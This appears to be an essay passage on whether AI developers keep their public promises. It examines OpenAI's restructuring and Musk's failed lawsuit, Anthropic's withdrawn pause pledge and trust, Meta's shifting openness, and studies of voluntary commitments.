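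Alnoor Ebrahim of the Fletcher School pointed out in February 2026 that the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filing no longer included "safely". The new statement is almost the same as the mission in the 2018 Charter, which didn't include the word either, so OpenAI may just have made its documents match. OpenAI also removed the phrase about being unconstrained by a need for financial return. That change is more informative, because the phrase had ruled out such a constraint, and by then OpenAI's investors plainly expected a return.

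### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI began taking investors in 2019 through a for-profit subsidiary and capped their returns. The caps were so high that, according to the court's order, the subsidiary could pay out more than $250 billion before the non-profit received what was left. Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion in profits on its first $1 billion. The cap on its $10 billion investment of 2023 began at $60 billion and was to grow by 20% a year from January 2025, which would have brought it to about $372 billion after ten increases.

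In October 2025, OpenAI abolished the capped-profit structure. The subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh both profit and a public purpose named in its charter. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) reports that the Foundation received 26% of the new company, Microsoft 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. By 2026 the Foundation's share had fallen to about 22.5%.

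A shareholder with 22.5% would not normally control a company. The Foundation's control comes from special rights to appoint and remove the company's directors, and from terms that the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated before they let the restructuring go ahead:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not weigh shareholders' returns against it.
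- The Foundation's safety and security committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model.
- Most of the Foundation's directors must be independent, and within a year at least two of them had to be people who did not also sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice of important changes to how it is governed.

OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its tax filing at about the time it accepted its first enforceable safety duties. On the three tests, these terms are far better than any mission statement. They bar any release that the safety committee has forbidden, and public officials can sue to enforce them. The attorneys general are also willing to sue OpenAI, as California's did in November 2026.

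The terms do less to let outsiders see how oversight works. If the safety committee never objected to a release, outsiders could not tell whether it had found nothing wrong or had not looked hard. The overlap between the two boards is also a problem, because a director who approves a product at one meeting may have to judge its dangers for the Foundation at another. Murray and Andhov, both law professors, conclude that the Foundation formally controls the company but that OpenAI is in practice "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder".

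OpenAI's earlier structure had already shown that formal power may not be enough. On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board exercised its right to dismiss Altman, saying it had lost confidence in his candour. Employees and investors, including Microsoft, pressed for his return, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The board could not run OpenAI without the people who wanted him back. The safety committee could face the same pressure if it halted a release worth billions of dollars.

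People outside the company have even less power. Shareholders can sue a Delaware public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, but only if together they hold at least 2% of its shares, which would be worth about $17 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. Users can't sue on this ground in either case, even though the public purpose is meant to benefit people like them.

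### What Musk claimed

Musk's lawsuit was the most serious attempt so far to enforce OpenAI's mission. He gave OpenAI about $38 million, mostly in quarterly payments in 2016 and 2017, and kept paying for its offices until September 2020. He sued in August 2024, claiming that his gifts had created a charitable trust on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and remain a non-profit.

Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaking that trust, defrauding him and enriching themselves unjustly. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he asked the court to unwind the for-profit structure and send $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (AP, 2026) adds that he wanted Altman off the board.

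Musk had commercial interests of his own. He founded xAI, a competitor, in 2023, and OpenAI argued that he was trying to damage a rival he had failed to control. When the founders were discussing how to raise money, he had proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow". That proposal is hard to reconcile with a belief that OpenAI had to stay independent of business, though according to the court's order he also insisted that it remain philanthropic.

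OpenAI first argued that Musk had no right to sue. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's Supreme Court then allowed people with a special interest in a trust to sue as well. A later court let a donor sue the University of California for not filling a professorship he had funded as agreed. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could sue as a donor, even though his money had passed through intermediaries. Her ruling makes it somewhat easier to enforce a charity's mission, but only for people who have given it money.

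### The evidence on openness and the non-profit

The judge decided only whether there was enough evidence to hold a trial, not which side was right. At that stage, a court has to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the party resisting the motion, in this case Musk.

The best evidence that OpenAI had abandoned openness was a 2019 contract that gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to commercialise one of its models for a year, during which the model could not be open source. A promise to "seek" to open-source something leaves a lot of room, but OpenAI had agreed not to do it for that model and that year. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had seen the problem in March 2018, when he wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on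 its back".

OpenAI could counter with the January 2016 email in which Musk agreed that it did not have to share its science. Musk's condition about openness therefore looks weaker than his condition about the non-profit.

The most damaging evidence about the non-profit came from Brockman's private notes. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the non-profit or left. Altman and Brockman assured him they wanted to keep it. After a meeting with Musk that November, Brockman wrote that they really wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a social purpose. He didn't want to say they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him.

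Brockman's 2017 notes may show him planning to deceive a donor, or arguing himself out of it. OpenAI did not create the for-profit subsidiary until 2019, and then moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property there. Brockman had asked in the notes what would take him to $1 billion, and AP reports that his stake is now worth about $30 billion.

OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a non-profit. Its lawyers also argued that Musk's gifts were not specific enough to create a trust, and repeatedly pointed out that the non-profit's stake in the company was worth roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The size of that stake is a strong answer to the charge that the founders stripped the charity of its assets, but it doesn't address the charge that they changed its purpose, since a non-profit that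 wanted AI to be openly shared would not necessarily accept shares in a closed company as a substitute.

The lawyers' closing arguments were largely about whom to trust. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk's lawyer told jurors the defendants could not win if the jury did not believe Altman, and recalled that OpenAI's own board had stopped trusting him in 2023. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the other important witnesses and the documents supported Altman, and that none supported Musk. A court that has to enforce a vague promise must judge people's good will, which an enforceable promise was supposed to make unnecessary.

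### A verdict about time

The jury did not have to choose between them because it found that Musk had sued too late. Its nine members reached this verdict unanimously on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims.

International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives a different cutoff date for each of three counts in Musk's lawsuit. A count failed if he knew or should have known of the harm before its cutoff. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, counted back from August 2024, so those cutoffs were August 2021 and August 2022. The cutoff for the count against Microsoft was November 2021, because he did not add the company to the case until November 2024.

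Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports that Musk said the breach was not complete, or he was not aware of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on profit. OpenAI pointed to its 2019 for-profit subsidiary, which it had announced publicly and described to Musk in advance. When Microsoft licensed GPT-3 in September 2020, Musk wrote that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. The remark supports his complaint about openness, but it also weakens his argument about timing because he made it almost a year before the earliest deadline.

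Gradual change is therefore hard to challenge in court. The first small step may not provide enough evidence of a breach, and by the time the breach is obvious, it may be too late.

Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, explains that the jurors first had to decide whether each claim was filed too late. They found that the claims were, so under the verdict form's instructions they skipped the remaining questions. No one has therefore decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust that required openness, whether OpenAI broke it, whether its leaders enriched themselves unjustly or whether Microsoft helped. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". He is right that the jury did not reject his claims on the substance, but it did not uphold them either, so the verdict does not support his claim that the only open question is when Altman and Brockman stole a charity.

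Musk immediately said he would appeal. The day after the verdict, he asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. A party normally cannot appeal until the whole case is over, and his competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are still undecided. By mid-August the judge had not entered that judgment and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reported only that he had said he would appeal. His company xAI has gone to the same appeal court in a separate case about trade secrets.

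An appeal would probably not settle the larger question. Murray and Andhov expect the appeal court to consider only a narrow legal point, such as when a reasonable person should have realised that OpenAI had changed. The judge said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the claims "on the spot". The competition claims, and another competition case that goes to trial in Texas in March 2027, do not concern the mission.

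### Anthropic's trust and its dropped pledge

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, which rules out very little. But the company has an unusual way to enforce it, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees own no shares, and Anthropic gave them the power to appoint a growing number of its directors, up to a majority. A board that answers to people with no money at stake might accept a loss that ordinary directors would refuse.

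Anthropic's trust has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, but it lets investors overrule the trustees who are supposed to restrain them. Second, the trustees act mainly by choosing directors and, unlike OpenAI's safety committee, cannot directly stop a release.

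In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic made a promise much more specific than its mission. It said it would pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. This ruled out something very profitable, and outsiders could have checked at least part of the promise because Anthropic published the capability levels that would require stronger safeguards.

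In February 2026 Anthropic removed that pledge. Under the new policy, Semafor reported, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The board approved the change, and no trustee is known to have objected publicly. The trust may have considered the change carefully and agreed with it, but it did not stop the company from dropping its most demanding promise.

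Anthropic partly replaced the pledge with disclosure. It now publishes safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, and METR's public criticism of one report shows that outsiders can use them. This makes Anthropic easier to check, but the company has also reduced the commitments that others can hold it to. If a risk report shows that a model is dangerous, readers have no promise to cite when the company trains the next one.

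### Meta's promise of openness

Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, committed Meta to open-source AI in a July 2024 letter that compared Llama to Linux. He also gave a business reason, saying that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models and so lost little by giving them away. A few months earlier, he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop publishing its models if their capabilities changed so that publishing them became irresponsible.

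Meta then invested heavily in a new AI laboratory led by Alexandr Wang, after buying part of his company, Scale AI. In April 2026 the laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, and kept the weights closed. In August Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg called on the United States to lower the barriers to open models.

Hardin's account explains Meta's decisions better than Baier's. Meta published its best models when it gave up little by doing so, held one back after its spending had grown, and published again when it saw a reason to. This doesn't show bad faith, since Zuckerberg had said openly that his policy suited Meta's business. But a customer who relied on his letter and expected to download the successor to Llama 4 had no more protection than someone who relied on Anthropic to pause.

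A promise to be open does have the advantage that each release permanently fulfills part of it. Even if Meta decides to keep its next model closed, it can't take back Llama 3.1, because thousands of people have copies. By contrast, a developer that has paused training for a year can resume the next day.

Someone choosing between developers should therefore give much more weight to what they have already published than to what they say they will publish. Relying on Meta's past releases doesn't require trusting its intentions, but those releases are weak evidence of what it will do when the next model could earn a lot of money.

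### How often companies keep their word

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed up to eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as outside testing, reporting and the security of model weights. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies' public conduct against these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was just over 50%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, which is a reason to be cautious about treating it as unusually unreliable.

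The companies scored lowest on protecting their weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. The scores measure only what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have protected its weights well but kept its methods private, for which security is a good reason. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot see whether companies keep these promises than that the companies break them.

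In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much more capable than people. The promise was specific and expensive, but outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI kept it. In May 2024, after the team had broken up, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount, citing people familiar with its work.

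At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google joined other companies in promising to be open about how they test their models for danger. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety report, which it published weeks later. In a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its commitment. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. Nobody had the power to decide who was right, so the dispute ended there.

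Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The figure was 55% among the AI experts it surveyed, so the doubts don't come mainly from ignorance of the technology. The public was no more confident in the government, with 62% doubting that it would regulate AI effectively.

Many people use AI without being willing to trust it. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 66% said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. This gap roughly matches Baier's distinction between reliance and trust. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are evidence that it is useful, but a company that cites them as a sign of public trust is claiming too much. O'Neill would add that none of these percentages measures how much trust the companies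 deserve.

### When a change of mind is justified

A company that never changed its principles would be dangerous in a field that changes as fast as AI. Similarly, doctors who have promised to prescribe a drug should stop if a trial shows it causes heart attacks. Altman defends OpenAI's freedom to change on these grounds, and promises that the company will be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change.

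Altman's promise rules out only secret changes, and nobody can enforce it. It is still useful, because an explanation gives critics something to examine. OpenAI's tax filing for 2024, which came before the promise, dropped words from the company's mission without giving a reason.

New evidence justifies a company in departing from a promise when the company has learned something it did not know when it made the promise, and when that discovery affects the promise's purpose rather than just how hard it is to keep. The company should also disclose what it learned before it acts, and give people without a stake enough information to judge. OpenAI's decision to publish the full GPT-2 meets these conditions well, because its tests had suggested that the danger of misuse was small and it published the results.

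The move away from a pure non-profit is harder to judge. The founders realised in 2017 how much money AGI would take, and a charity that could not afford the research would not have achieved its purpose. That was a good reason to change the structure, but it did not justify assuring a donor that the structure would stay if they already intended to change it. The jury did not reach the question of whether they had done this. The need for money also does not explain why the caps on investors' returns had to be so high or why they had to be removed.

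Anthropic announced the change openly and argued that the world might end up in more danger if it paused and less careful developers took the lead. However, it knew in 2023 that it had competitors who might not stop, and a later version of its policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had already created the same danger. The speed of the race may have surprised Anthropic, but a pledge to pause is most valuable when others are racing, and Kaplan's argument would have applied on almost any day since the company made the pledge. Anthropic seems to have changed course more because the pledge proved hard to keep than because of new evidence.

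A company can keep the freedom to change its plans and still give people a reason to trust it if it lets someone else judge the evidence for a change. For example, a developer that promises to publish a model's weights after two years could deposit a copy with an independent body. That body would publish the weights on the agreed date unless it found that they had become a serious danger. The developer could still argue for a delay, but it would have to convince people who would not profit from one.
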